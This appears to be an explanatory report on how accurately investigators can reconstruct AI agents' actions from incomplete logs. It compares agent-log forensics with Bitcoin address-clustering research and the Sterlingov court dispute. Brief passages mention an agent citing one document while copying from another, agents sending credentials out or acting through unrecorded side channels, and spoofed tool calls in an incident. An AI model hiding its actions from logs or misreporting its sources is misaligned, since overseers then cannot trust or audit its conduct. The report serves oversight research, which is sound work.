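To measure how accurate a reconstruction is, researchers need an independent record of what happened. They usually start with a complete record, hide part of it, and check what a person or program infers from the rest. Tests like this exist for parts of the problem, such as identifying an agent's goal or the source of a value it used. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of links in an agent's run.

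### Supported findings and lucky guesses

An investigator's answer can be correct even if the supplied records don't establish it. In a real investigation, there is no known answer to check against, so nobody can tell correct guesses from wrong ones. It therefore matters whether a finding is supported, meaning that the supplied records establish it.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models respect this distinction when they read agents' logs. The logs came from a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The agents had to write a short explanation before each action and list the inputs they were relying on, using labels such as `in-3`. A separate table recorded which input each label referred to.

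A fixed rule picked one action from each run and one value that the agent had used in it, such as an account number. This gave 64 usable cases from 96 runs. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered three questions about each case:

1. Did the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contained the value?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite as the basis for its action?

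The answer to question 3 is the set of earlier records that contain the value and that the agent's labels refer to. A program worked out the correct answers from the complete logs, so the scores did not depend on anyone's judgement.

In one case, the agent read a file containing a bill, sent money to the account number on the bill, and gave `in-3` as its basis. The readers received the tool log and the agent's explanation, but not the user's request. They could therefore establish that the account number appeared in the result of the file read, but not whether the user had also supplied it. With the table, a reader could answer question 3 by looking up `in-3`, which referred to the result of the file read. Without the table, the justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet correctly named the bill both times, but the evidence supported its answer only when it had the table.

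Yun and colleagues scored each answer in several ways to capture this difference. Let $y$ be the reader's answer, $v$ the answer that the supplied records justify, and $\bot$ the answer "insufficient evidence". Grounded correctness $G$ and supported definite correctness $D$ are

$$G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = v \text{ and } y \neq \bot \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

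A reader who rightly declines to answer gets $G = 1$ and $D = 0$. A separate score measures agreement with the complete record and gives credit for correct guesses. An unsupported assertion is any claim that goes beyond the supplied records, even a true one. Without the table, Sonnet's answer about the bill matched the complete record but scored zero on both $G$ and $D$ and counted as an unsupported assertion.

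A reader needed the table to answer question 3 in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36 they did not, for example because the agent had listed no basis. The results for the 28 cases were as follows.

| Answer to question 3 | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified "insufficient evidence" | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Supported definite answer | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
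| Unsupported assertion | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Other error | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported assertions that matched the complete record | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Even without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases. Its 26 unsupported assertions came from then assuming that the agent had cited one of those records.

That assumption was reasonable. In 24 of the 28 cases the agent had cited a record containing the value, and Sonnet's unsupported assertions were right 85 percent of the time. An investigator could fairly report such a link as probable. But these rates come from this set of logs, and Luna's unsupported assertions were right only 57 percent of the time. The assumption is also most likely to be wrong where investigators most need the answer, such as when an agent copied a value from one document while citing another.

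An earlier experiment on the same cases suggests that a partial clue prompted the guessing. When the readers had only the tool log, without the agent's explanation or labels, both correctly answered "insufficient evidence" to question 3 in all 64 cases. When they also had the explanation and labels, but still no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. The extra material made some definite answers possible but also led the readers to claim links they could not check.

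Supplying the table raised the number of grounded answers across all 64 cases from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Sonnet's agreement with the complete record rose only from 46 to 49, because many of its earlier guesses had been right. Scoring agreement alone would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

Even with the table, each reader got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. Yun and colleagues also ran a version in which random strings replaced labels like `in-3`. Across both versions, the readers made 58 errors with the table. They included an extra record in 26 of these and declined to answer without good reason in 21. Without the table, random labels did not reliably stop the guessing. Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

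Agreement between two AI readers does not confirm a finding either. In 11 cases without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same answer, and it matched the complete record, but the evidence they had did not support it. They had read the same records and probably followed the same cue.

Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searched for exact matches and, when the table was available, looked up labels in it. The program answered or abstained correctly in all 64 cases, with and without the table. This is unsurprising because similar matching rules define the correct answers, but it shows that an investigator can check this kind of claim without a model.

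The error rates may not hold in other settings. The cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and both readers ran with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often real logs lack one. Even a supported answer to question 3 shows only what the agent cited, and an agent can cite a record that didn't affect its choice.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Auditable Agents*. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant record, no one can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, suppose an agent needs a person's approval before it sends an email. If the log has 10,000 emails and no record of approvals, an accurate reader would have to call compliance undecidable for every email.

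### Identifying a goal from a fraction of the actions

Tests of goal recognition show how accuracy falls as more of the record disappears. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) used standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Each problem listed an average of about 14 possible goals, one of them correct. The problems' creators had randomly deleted actions from complete plans, which averaged about 21 actions, and kept the rest in order.

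The study compared language models with an older method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The landmark method picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks in the record. An answer could name several goals tied for first and counted as correct if the true goal was among them. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of goals named in parentheses.

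| Actions observed | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% (1.3) | 67% (4.9) | 47% (4.6) |
| 30% | 59% (1.2) | 69% (3.5) | 37% (2.0) |
| 50% | 69% (1.1) | 77% (2.7) | 45% (1.7) |
| 70% | 87% (1.1) | 86% (2.0) | 55% (1.4) |
| 100% | 99% (1.2) | 97% (1.3) | 79% (1.3) |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, appears to do best on sparse records, but it named almost five goals per problem when given a tenth of the actions, while the landmark method usually named one. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell when the visible share rose from 10 to 30 percent, because it narrowed its answer from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the right one. GPT-5.4 also missed the goal in about a fifth of the problems when given every action, so missing records don't explain all its errors. The prompt required the models to give their scores before their explanations, which may have hurt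 their performance.

Accuracy rises faster as more of a plan becomes visible when the possible plans overlap less. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) reports results for Monroe, a standard test set with 10 types of goal and plans of about 10 actions. With 10 percent of the plan visible, or about one action, the new method put the true goal among its top three guesses 65 percent of the time. The rate for an older method was 30 percent, about the same as picking three of the ten goals at random. With 30 percent visible, both methods reached 100 percent, because most of the plans diverge after the first few actions.

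These conditions are favourable for an investigator because the true goal is always on the list, every visible action is accurate, and the gaps in Gusmão and colleagues' problems are random. AI agents' logs are often missing a whole block of activity or everything sent through one route, and a random deletion test does not measure accuracy under that kind of loss.

### Rebuilding programs and files from a trace

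*Trace2ST* (2026) describes language-model agents that reconstruct the software of industrial controllers from recordings of the controllers' inputs and outputs. On new inputs, the outputs of 31 reconstructed programs agreed with the originals' 80 percent of the time on average, and only one program matched exactly. Most of the errors were in branches of the code that never ran during the recordings.

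The researchers then gave new agents one more recording, made with different inputs. Agreement on further unseen inputs rose to 98 percent, and 20 of the 31 programs matched exactly. They concluded that the model was capable enough but had lacked evidence in the first attempts. Investigators can similarly take a script that an AI agent left behind and run it on new inputs. However, such experiments cannot recover a command from a session that has ended unless the command left some other trace.

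Often no complete copy of the original state survives, so a reconstruction can't be scored directly. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses replay as a substitute. Its system rebuilds the files a coding agent was working on from fragments in the trace, filling gaps by inference or from public sources. It then reruns the agent's recorded tool calls in the rebuilt workspace and compares each result with the recorded one. When the results differ, the system revises the files or the environment and tries again.

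A perfect replay score shows that the reconstruction is consistent with the trace, but not that it is correct, because a file that no recorded call depended on could contain anything. A failed replay can be more informative. For example, if an agent read the same file twice and got different contents, with no recorded change in between, no single starting version of the file can reproduce both results. Something outside the recorded calls must have changed the file, perhaps another program or the agent itself through an unrecorded route.

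### Finding the faulty step in a complete transcript

In most tests of AI models reading agent transcripts, the model is given the transcript of a failed task and must find the step that went wrong. This requires judging what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A model that picks the wrong step may still correctly identify which command ran at every step, so low scores on these tests don't show that models are bad at recovering actions. The scores are relevant to attempts to explain an incident or assign responsibility for it.

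*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 58 came from a team designed by people and 126 from teams assembled by software. Experts labelled the decisive step in each run (the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success) and the agent that took it.

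Early methods did little better than chance at finding the decisive step in a run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for a model that read the log step by step. That model found the decisive step in 7 percent of the human-designed runs and 18 percent of the others, while random choice would have found it in 4 and 19 percent. The paper's own method traces how an error passes from one step to the next, selects up to four candidate steps, and asks a model which repair would have rescued the task. The method found the decisive step in 33 and 50 percent of runs, the best scores in the paper's October 2026 comparison, and named the responsible agent in 74 and 67 percent.

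Liao and colleagues got these scores with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and three newer open models scored lower with the same method. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested seven models on Who&When and five other sets of transcripts, and counted an answer as correct if it named the labelled step or one of the three steps before it. Even with this allowance, it reports average accuracies of only 40 to 44 percent. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but not the strongest ones released since, which may do better.

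TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether readers can find every error in a transcript. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it contains 148 transcripts in which people marked 841 errors, and it scores both the location and the type of each error. An October 2026 audit, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), used 143 of these transcripts to test whether GPT-4o could locate a single labelled step. Given each step's name, status and attributes, GPT-4o never picked the exact step and came within two steps of it in 18 percent of transcripts.

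Scores on TRAIL are hard to compare across papers because researchers define joint accuracy differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a reader's reported errors that match a marked error in both location and type. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of marked errors that the reader finds. If a transcript has six marked errors and a reader correctly reports one of them and nothing else, the reader scores 100 percent by the first definition and 17 percent by the second.

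The labels are also open to doubt. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested them by restarting coding agents from reconstructed points along failed runs and estimating the chance of success from each point. If a labelled mistake had caused the failure, the chance of success should have dropped at that step. For 66 percent of the labels, which came from four AI judges, it did not. The judges identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers, and judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also reported mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs.

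Part of the low scores on these benchmarks may therefore reflect disagreement about the right answer. *Who&When Pro* avoids relying on opinion by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then introducing an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only cases in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, although errors that researchers insert may be easier or harder to spot than those that agents make themselves. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even here, some runs have several acceptable answers.

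### What happens when part of the transcript is missing

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with the full input to the model at every step. They then removed some of this information and asked an AI reader to name the component responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

| Record supplied | Component correct | Step correct |
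|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (the task, settings and system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy in finding the step nearly halved even though every version kept all the agents' outputs, because the reader could no longer see what information each component had when it acted. Many ordinary logs, including OpenClaw's, lack this information. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 runs in Who&When, which has outputs but not full inputs, and judged that at least 21 percent contained too little information for a developer to identify the cause reliably.

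Errors near the start of a run were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, readers found the decisive step in 8 percent of cases when it fell in the first third of the run and in 52 percent when it fell in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later, so if a log keeps only the end of a session, the visible failure may be far from its cause. Letting the reader rerun the system from suspect steps raised overall step accuracy from 30 to 33 percent.

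Small gaps can matter too, because agents often correct their own mistakes quickly. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 transcripts of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two models proposed labels for the errors, and three researchers checked each label. The agents undid 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. Where timing could be measured, half of the corrections took at most two steps on desktop tasks and at most three on web tasks. In 172 of the 725 cases, the transcript contained no sign that the agent had noticed the error.

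A gap of a few steps could hide both a mistake and its correction. If it hid only the correction, the agent would appear to have left the mistake in place.

Duan and colleagues also ran a test that resembles reading a log that stops at an error. They gave a prediction system the task and up to five steps ending at the error, and had it predict whether the agent went on to fix the error. On 238 errors from tasks outside its training data, the system was right 74 to 77 percent of the time, depending on which model had made the error. Always predicting a fix would have been right 56 to 67 percent of the time.

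## How accurate is blockchain tracing, which also works from a partial record?

For over a decade, cryptocurrency tracers have inferred hidden facts from an incomplete record called a blockchain, a public ledger of payments. Bitcoin's blockchain, the oldest, identifies payers and recipients only by address, a string of letters and digits that works like an account number. A person can create any number of addresses, so the tracer's main task is to work out which ones have the same owner. Researchers have tested this kind of inference on tens of millions of payments, far more cases than the tests on AI agents' transcripts have used.

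### What the ledger shows and hides

Bitcoin's ledger records the amount, time, and sending and receiving addresses of every payment. It doesn't record who owns the addresses or any deals that people make elsewhere. When two customers of an exchange (a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency) trade with each other, the exchange can update its own books without moving any coins on the ledger. A person can also hand over an address without leaving a trace on the ledger, by giving someone its private key, the secret code that authorises spending from it.

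An agent's log has comparable gaps.

| | Bitcoin's ledger | An agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | Payments between addresses | Tool calls and their results |
| Labels | Addresses | Sessions, accounts and access tokens |
| Who is behind a label | One owner may have thousands of addresses | Several agents may share an account |
| Activity left out | Trades inside an exchange, handovers of keys | Side channels, scripts that run later |
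| Outside records that help | An exchange's customer files | Logs of package servers and other services |

The ledger is a much better record than an agent's log in three respects. It is complete for the payments it covers, so a tracer can list every payment from an address. Thousands of computers keep copies, which makes past entries very hard to alter, whereas some transcripts from the July 2026 incident contained spoofed tool calls. Money is also conserved, so an address that received 10 bitcoins and paid out 7, including fees, still holds 3. But an agent that sends a credential to an outside server still has it and can send it again, so an investigator can't count the copies by checking what is left.

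An agent's log has the advantage of containing commands, file names and text that may point to whoever produced them, whereas a Bitcoin payment has little besides amounts and technical settings. Error rates from Bitcoin therefore can't be applied directly to agents' logs. But tracers join labels into groups much as an investigator joins sessions, and the errors build up in the same way.

### Two ways to link addresses

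Tracers rely mostly on two heuristics, or rules of thumb, that depend on how Bitcoin handles money. A wallet holds separate amounts, each received in an earlier payment, and the owner has to spend each amount whole. Any surplus comes back to the payer as change, often at a new address that the wallet software creates.

Suppose Alice has 0.6 bitcoin at address A1, 0.5 at A2 and 0.4 at A3. She pays Bob 0.8 and later pays a shop 0.6.

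| Payment | From | To | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Bob | A1 (0.6), A2 (0.5) | B1 (0.8), A4 (0.299) | 0.001 |
| To the shop | A3 (0.4), A4 (0.299) | S1 (0.6), A5 (0.098) | 0.001 |

On the real ledger, all seven addresses would look like random strings. A tracer has to discover that five of them are Alice's.

Under the shared-spending heuristic, a tracer assumes that addresses spent together in one payment have the same owner. Spending from an address requires its private key, so whoever paid Bob probably had the keys to both A1 and A2. By the same reasoning, A3 and A4 probably have the same owner. The tracer now has two pairs of addresses and no link between them.

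The tracer can link the two pairs of addresses with the change heuristic. One of the two outputs of the payment to Bob is probably Alice's change, and the tracer has to work out which. People often pay round sums, and 0.8 is rounder than 0.299. Also, if the price had been 0.299, Alice could have paid it from A2 alone and would have had no reason to use A1. Both clues suggest that A4 received the change, and the same clues in the payment to the shop add A5. The tracer now has all five of Alice's addresses in one cluster, although no single payment involved both A1 and A5.

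Either heuristic can fail. One way to hide from tracers is for several people to build a payment together, so that their addresses appear to have one owner. Change clues can mislead even when nobody is hiding. If Bob had charged 0.799, Alice's change would have been exactly 0.3, and the roundness clue would have pointed to Bob's address as hers. The clue about unnecessary inputs would still have pointed to A4.

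An investigator can make similar links between AI agents' sessions. Two sessions that use the same secret access token resemble two addresses spent together. A session that opens a file soon after another session wrote it may be continuing the same work, much as the change from a payment goes back to the payer. These links can be wrong, because agents can copy a token, and any agent with access to a shared folder can open the files in it.

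### How one wrong link spreads

A tracer who wrongly takes Bob's address for Alice's change does more than mislabel one address. If Bob has already spent from B1 together with his other addresses, all of them join Alice's cluster. This is a false merge. The number of false pairs it creates, meaning pairs of addresses that the clustering wrongly assigns to one owner, is the product of the two clusters' sizes. If one has 1,000 addresses and the other 2,000, a single wrong link creates

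$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

false pairs. Before the error, the two clusters contained about 2.5 million pairs, all correct. Afterwards there are about 4.5 million, and 44 percent of them are false. The same mistake between a cluster of 2,000 and a single address would have created only 2,000 false pairs. The share of links that are wrong therefore says little about how bad the clustering is, because the damage depends on which clusters the wrong links join.

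Missing a real link between the two clusters would also affect two million pairs, because addresses that belong together would stay separate. A later payment can reveal a missed link, but a false merge stays in place unless someone looks for it, and the merged cluster keeps gaining new addresses. *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* (He, He and colleagues, 2021) explains how repeated rounds of clustering can spread one wrong change link to many addresses, which makes the original mistake hard to find.

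False merges can pull many unrelated owners into one enormous cluster, which tracers call cluster collapse. The best-known case involved Mt. Gox, once a large Bitcoin exchange. For a time, it let customers import private keys from their own wallets. The exchange could then spend from a customer's old address together with its own addresses, and this shared spending would link them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) reports that the cluster around Mt. Gox had more than 10 million addresses by early 2016.

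Harrigan and Fretter also found a way to spot likely false merges. Clusters normally grow by absorbing small clusters, most often single addresses. Two large clusters rarely merge, so such a merge is a reason to suspect an error. They found that, of the 0.01 percent of transactions that enlarged clusters most during Mt. Gox's lifetime, the majority spent money from the Mt. Gox cluster. An investigator could apply the same check to AI agents by reviewing any single piece of evidence that joins two large groups of sessions.

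### How well does shared spending work?

Harrigan and Fretter spend much of their study explaining why such a simple rule links so many addresses. They examined the ledger's first seven years, about 107 million transactions. Bitcoin's creator had advised people to use a new address for every payment, but many owners reused old ones, and each reuse gave tracers another chance to link addresses. Owners also combined money from different addresses when they could have avoided it.

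Large services made tracing easier still. Excluding Mt. Gox, 1,955 clusters had at least 1,000 addresses each. Together they held 16 percent of all addresses and received 23 percent of all transaction outputs. A tracer who identifies the service behind such a cluster, for example by making a small deposit at an exchange, learns one side of many payments at once. But this depends on how the service manages its money. Coinbase, a major exchange, did not form a cluster that revealed all its dealings with customers.

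These findings describe the clusters but don't test them against known owners. Harrigan and Fretter cite a 2015 master's thesis by Jonas Nick at ETH Zurich that does. Nick exploited a flaw in lightweight wallets, which don't store the whole ledger and have to request the payments that concern them from other computers. Those requests leaked the addresses in each wallet. Nick obtained the addresses in 37,585 wallets this way, without using any clustering heuristic, so he could check the heuristics against them. Shared spending identified more than 69 percent of the addresses.

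That figure measures how much the heuristic finds, not how often it adds someone else's address, which is the error that could implicate the wrong person. The heuristic also missed up to 31 percent of addresses, so a tracer shouldn't treat a cluster as a complete list of someone's holdings. Nick's sample came from one type of wallet, so the figure may be different for exchanges or for people who take care to keep their addresses apart.

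He and colleagues are more optimistic about false merges. They write that the accuracy of shared spending "can reach 100%" if nobody uses a mixing service, which pools people's coins to hide where they came from. They argue that a payer must sign for every address used. But a valid signature shows only that the payer had the key, and at Mt. Gox two parties could have the same key. The rule is reliable only when people don't share keys, and the ledger doesn't record whether they do.

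### Testing the change heuristic on 35 million payments

Identifying change, the bitcoin that a transaction returns to the sender, is harder, and until 2021 researchers had little data for testing methods of doing it. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) built a test set from the ledger by using later transactions to determine which output of an earlier one was change.

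In the example above, suppose Alice receives more money at A1 and then spends it together with A4. This shared spending shows that A1 and A4 have the same owner, so A4 must have received the change when Alice paid Bob. Möser and Narayanan searched the ledger up to June 2021 for payments with two outputs where later shared spending had revealed the change in this way. They then tested whether other clues would have identified the change correctly.

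The search produced 53.41 million payments, of which Möser and Narayanan kept 35.26 million. Most of the payments they removed, 15.17 million, were too easy because the change address was already known when the payment took place. One gambling site, SatoshiDice, had made 5.77 million payments with only 50 change addresses. Removing these easy payments makes the test harder. Möser and Narayanan also removed ambiguous payments, which makes the test easier. These included 0.97 million in which both outputs appeared to belong to the payer, and payments from clusters that had probably collapsed.

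They tested 26 versions of the change heuristic. Some compare the two outputs directly, as the roundness clue does, and others use how each output was later spent. Wallet programs differ in small technical details, so if only one output was later spent in a transaction that matches the original payment in those details, that output is probably the change.

The true positive rate in the table is the share of test cases in which a clue correctly identified the change output. The false positive rate is the share in which it picked the payment output instead. In the rest, the clue gave no answer. Because each test case has exactly one change output and one payment output, the first two columns determine how often a clue was right when it gave an answer.

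| Clue | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less round amount, loosest version | 46.7% | 1.2% | 97% |
| Less round amount, strictest version | 10.7% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Output smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% | 92% |
| Same type of address as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% | 88% |
| Later spent with the same time-lock habit | 30.7% | 0.3% | 99% |
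| Later spent with the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 69% |
| Later spent before the network had confirmed it, as the inputs were | 10.0% | 6.1% | 62% |

The best clues were right about 99 percent of the time but were inconclusive for more than two-thirds of payments. One example is the time lock, a setting that stops a payment from taking effect before a certain point. Some wallets set one automatically and most others don't, so it helps tell wallets apart. The number of outputs is much less distinctive because most payments have two.

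The usefulness of the clues also changed over time. Clues that compare the outputs directly found fewer change outputs in later years, probably because people paid fewer round sums. Clues based on technical habits found more as Bitcoin added optional features. When wallets began switching to a new transaction format in late 2017, these clues produced more right answers but also more wrong ones. A clue based on the usual behavior of an AI agent's harness could similarly lose accuracy after an update, so an error rate measured on last year's sessions may not apply to this year's.

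Combining the clues worked far better than any one of them alone. Möser and Narayanan trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. They kept payments from the same cluster on the same side of the split so the program couldn't do well just by recognising a payer from the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.06 percent, the random forest identified the change in 82 percent of payments. A simple vote among the clues identified it in 39 percent at the same false positive rate. Neither figure includes the roughly 860,000 payments for which none of the clues yielded an answer.

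Two further tests used data from outside the answer key. One used 11,196 ransom payments linked to the Locky and Cerber ransomware, and the other used 268,774 payments between known services such as exchanges. Möser and Narayanan report how often the program scored a randomly chosen change output higher than a randomly chosen payment. It did so 99.6 percent of the time for the ransom payments and 97.6 percent for the services, compared with 99.86 percent in the main test. The program therefore ranked a pair wrongly about 17 times as often for the services as in the main test. Some of this gap may come from errors in the labels, because for the services Möser and Narayanan assumed that the output going to the other service was the payment.

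### Why accurate links can still produce bad clusters

Möser and Narayanan then applied the program to about 300 million payments whose change was still unknown. They accepted only links to which the program gave a probability of at least 99 percent, which left 155.56 million. In the tests, that threshold had a false positive rate of 0.044 percent. If that rate held, about 130,000 of the accepted links were wrong, or fewer than one in a thousand.

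Yet clusters merged incorrectly, and one grew to 223.9 million addresses, including the old Mt. Gox cluster. To measure the damage, Möser and Narayanan checked 273 clusters already labeled as separate services, such as exchanges and gambling sites. The giant cluster contained 113 of them.

The services collapsed because they deal with each other's customers constantly. Two large exchanges may have hundreds of thousands of payments between them, and a tracer has to get every one right to keep the exchanges apart. Suppose each payment has a 0.044 percent chance of producing a false link, and the errors are independent. After 10,000 payments, the chance that at least one has merged the two exchanges is

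$$1 - (1 - 0.00044)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

Möser and Narayanan solved most of this problem by using the program's other predictions. When the program gave at least a 99 percent probability that an output was a payment to someone else, they kept the payer's and recipient's clusters separate, even if a later change link connected them. If Alice's cluster has clearly paid Bob's many times, one apparent change link between them is probably a mistake. The rule blocked 413,608 merges, though they accept that some may have been correct.

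The table below shows the effect on the 273 labelled services. It includes an older heuristic by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, which treats an output as change if its address was used only once. They had warned that the heuristic needed manual checking, but the test applied it without any.

| Method | False positive rate in tests | Wrongly merged services |
|---|---|---|
| Older heuristic, no manual checks | Not given | 177 in one giant cluster |
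| Random forest, no separation rule | 0.044% | 113 in one giant cluster |
| Random forest with separation rule | 0.044% | 7 cases |
| Random forest with separation rule | 0.1% | 12 cases |
| Random forest with separation rule | 1% | 60 cases |

Even with the separation rule, a false positive rate of 1 percent was far too high, because each mistake can join two large groups and there are hundreds of millions of chances to make one.

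The labels also reveal only some of the errors. They cover 273 services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, so a false merge between two private individuals would not show up. The largest remaining cluster had 40.5 million addresses. Möser and Narayanan trace it to the merging of many small clusters, over nine million of which had made only a single transaction, and the labels can't establish whether all those addresses had one owner.

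An investigator who groups AI agents' sessions faces a smaller version of this problem. Agents that work on the same task exchange files constantly, and each exchange could lead the investigator to mistake two agents for one. Evidence that two sessions belonged to different agents, such as both being active at the same moment under separate process numbers, can serve the same purpose as the separation rule. Investigators should collect this evidence before merging any sessions so they can check whether it is reliable, since one agent can also run several processes.

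Being too cautious also leads tracers to undercount payments. Möser and Narayanan calculated how much money 15 illegal online markets had sent to exchanges. The total was 823,839 bitcoins using shared spending alone, and adding change links raised it by 13.8 percent, to 937,330. The increase ranged from 2 percent for one market to 70 percent for another, so a tracer can't correct for missed links by adding a fixed percentage.

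### Why the answer key may flatter the method

Möser and Narayanan could include a payment in their answer key only if the payer later revealed the change by spending it with an address already linked to them. People who keep their addresses apart seldom do this, so the key underrepresents their payments. Möser and Narayanan acknowledge this bias, and some of its effects are visible in their data. Payments with three or more inputs made up 39 percent of the answer key but only 8 percent of the payments whose change was still unknown.

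This changes how useful some clues are. The clue based on finding an output smaller than every input works only when a payment has at least two inputs. It produced an answer for 33 percent of the payments in the answer key but only 13 percent of the others. A tracer who assumed 33 percent was typical would expect the clue to help more than twice as often as it does.

Selection can also raise accuracy. Suppose that 90 percent of owners are careless and a method links their addresses correctly 99 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are careful, and the method is right about them 60 percent of the time. If each group makes payments at the same rate, the method's true accuracy is

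$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 95.1\%.$$

If the answer key contained only careless owners, the measured accuracy would be 99 percent. That figure would be more misleading for an investigator whose suspects are mostly careful, because the accuracy for careful owners is 60 percent.

The answer key also introduces some circularity because it depends on shared spending. If shared spending has wrongly joined two owners, the key will count a wrong change link between them as correct. To look for such errors, Möser and Narayanan took 25 addresses from each of the 100 largest clusters in the key and looked up their labels on WalletExplorer, a website that names the owners of addresses. Only one cluster had addresses labeled with the names of two different services. This suggests that such errors are uncommon among large services, but WalletExplorer also groups addresses by heuristics, so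 its labels could contain some of the same mistakes.

Leaked wallets avoid the circularity because the wallet software keeps track of which addresses it holds, but they cover only people who used the leaky software. Records that police obtain from exchanges have a different bias, since they cover only customers of exchanges that keep records and answer legal requests. A study of methods for grouping AI agents' sessions would also have a biased sample if researchers confirmed the groups from names or notes that the agents had left in shared files. The test would omit agents that left neither, and those may well be the hardest to group.

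### The dispute over error rates in *United States v. Sterlingov*

Courts have had to decide whether tracing is reliable enough to use as evidence. The most thorough argument came in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, whom the US government accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service. Two of the government's experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of the tracing company Chainalysis, relied on the company's software, Reactor. The defence asked the court to exclude all evidence based on Reactor's clusters.

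US federal courts admit expert evidence only if the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges can consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether specialists accept it. Judges weigh these factors flexibly, so a method can fail one of them and still be admissible.

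Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, called Reactor "junk science". He argued that Chainalysis could not state its error rate or cite peer-reviewed evidence of its accuracy, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*. The defence also had a report from Jonelle Still, an investigator at the rival tracing company CipherTrace, who called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies, Fortune (2024) reported.

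The prosecution replied that investigators had checked the results in practice. According to Money Laundering Watch, Scholl had compared Reactor's clusters with exchange records that the government had subpoenaed. This is a much better test than asking whether the clusters look plausible, but it uses a selected sample, for the reasons above. The subpoenaed records can confirm clusters that involve those exchanges, but they can't show how often Reactor is wrong about addresses whose owners never used one.

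Judge Randolph Moss held hearings in the summer of 2023 and explained in an opinion of February 29, 2024 why he had admitted the evidence. He agreed with the defence that some of Reactor's heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not compile its errors to calculate an error rate. But he found substantial evidence that Reactor was highly reliable and that, if it made errors, they were on the side of caution. The defence could still challenge its accuracy before the jury.

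Caution matters because the two types of error affect a defendant differently. If Reactor leaves out some of a service's addresses, investigators may underestimate how much money passed through it. If it adds an address that belongs to someone else, they may attribute that person's dealings to the service. Software that avoids doubtful links makes more errors of omission and fewer false merges. But knowing that software is cautious isn't enough to tell how many false merges remain, and Möser and Narayanan's results show that very few can do great damage.

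Moss also noted that anyone with enough time could check a particular cluster by hand from the public ledger. This is a strength of blockchain evidence, because the defence could confirm that two addresses had appeared together in a payment without trusting Chainalysis. However, such a check can show only that the software applied its rule correctly, not that the addresses had one owner. Anyone who had checked the Mt. Gox cluster by hand would have found the same payments and made the same false merge.

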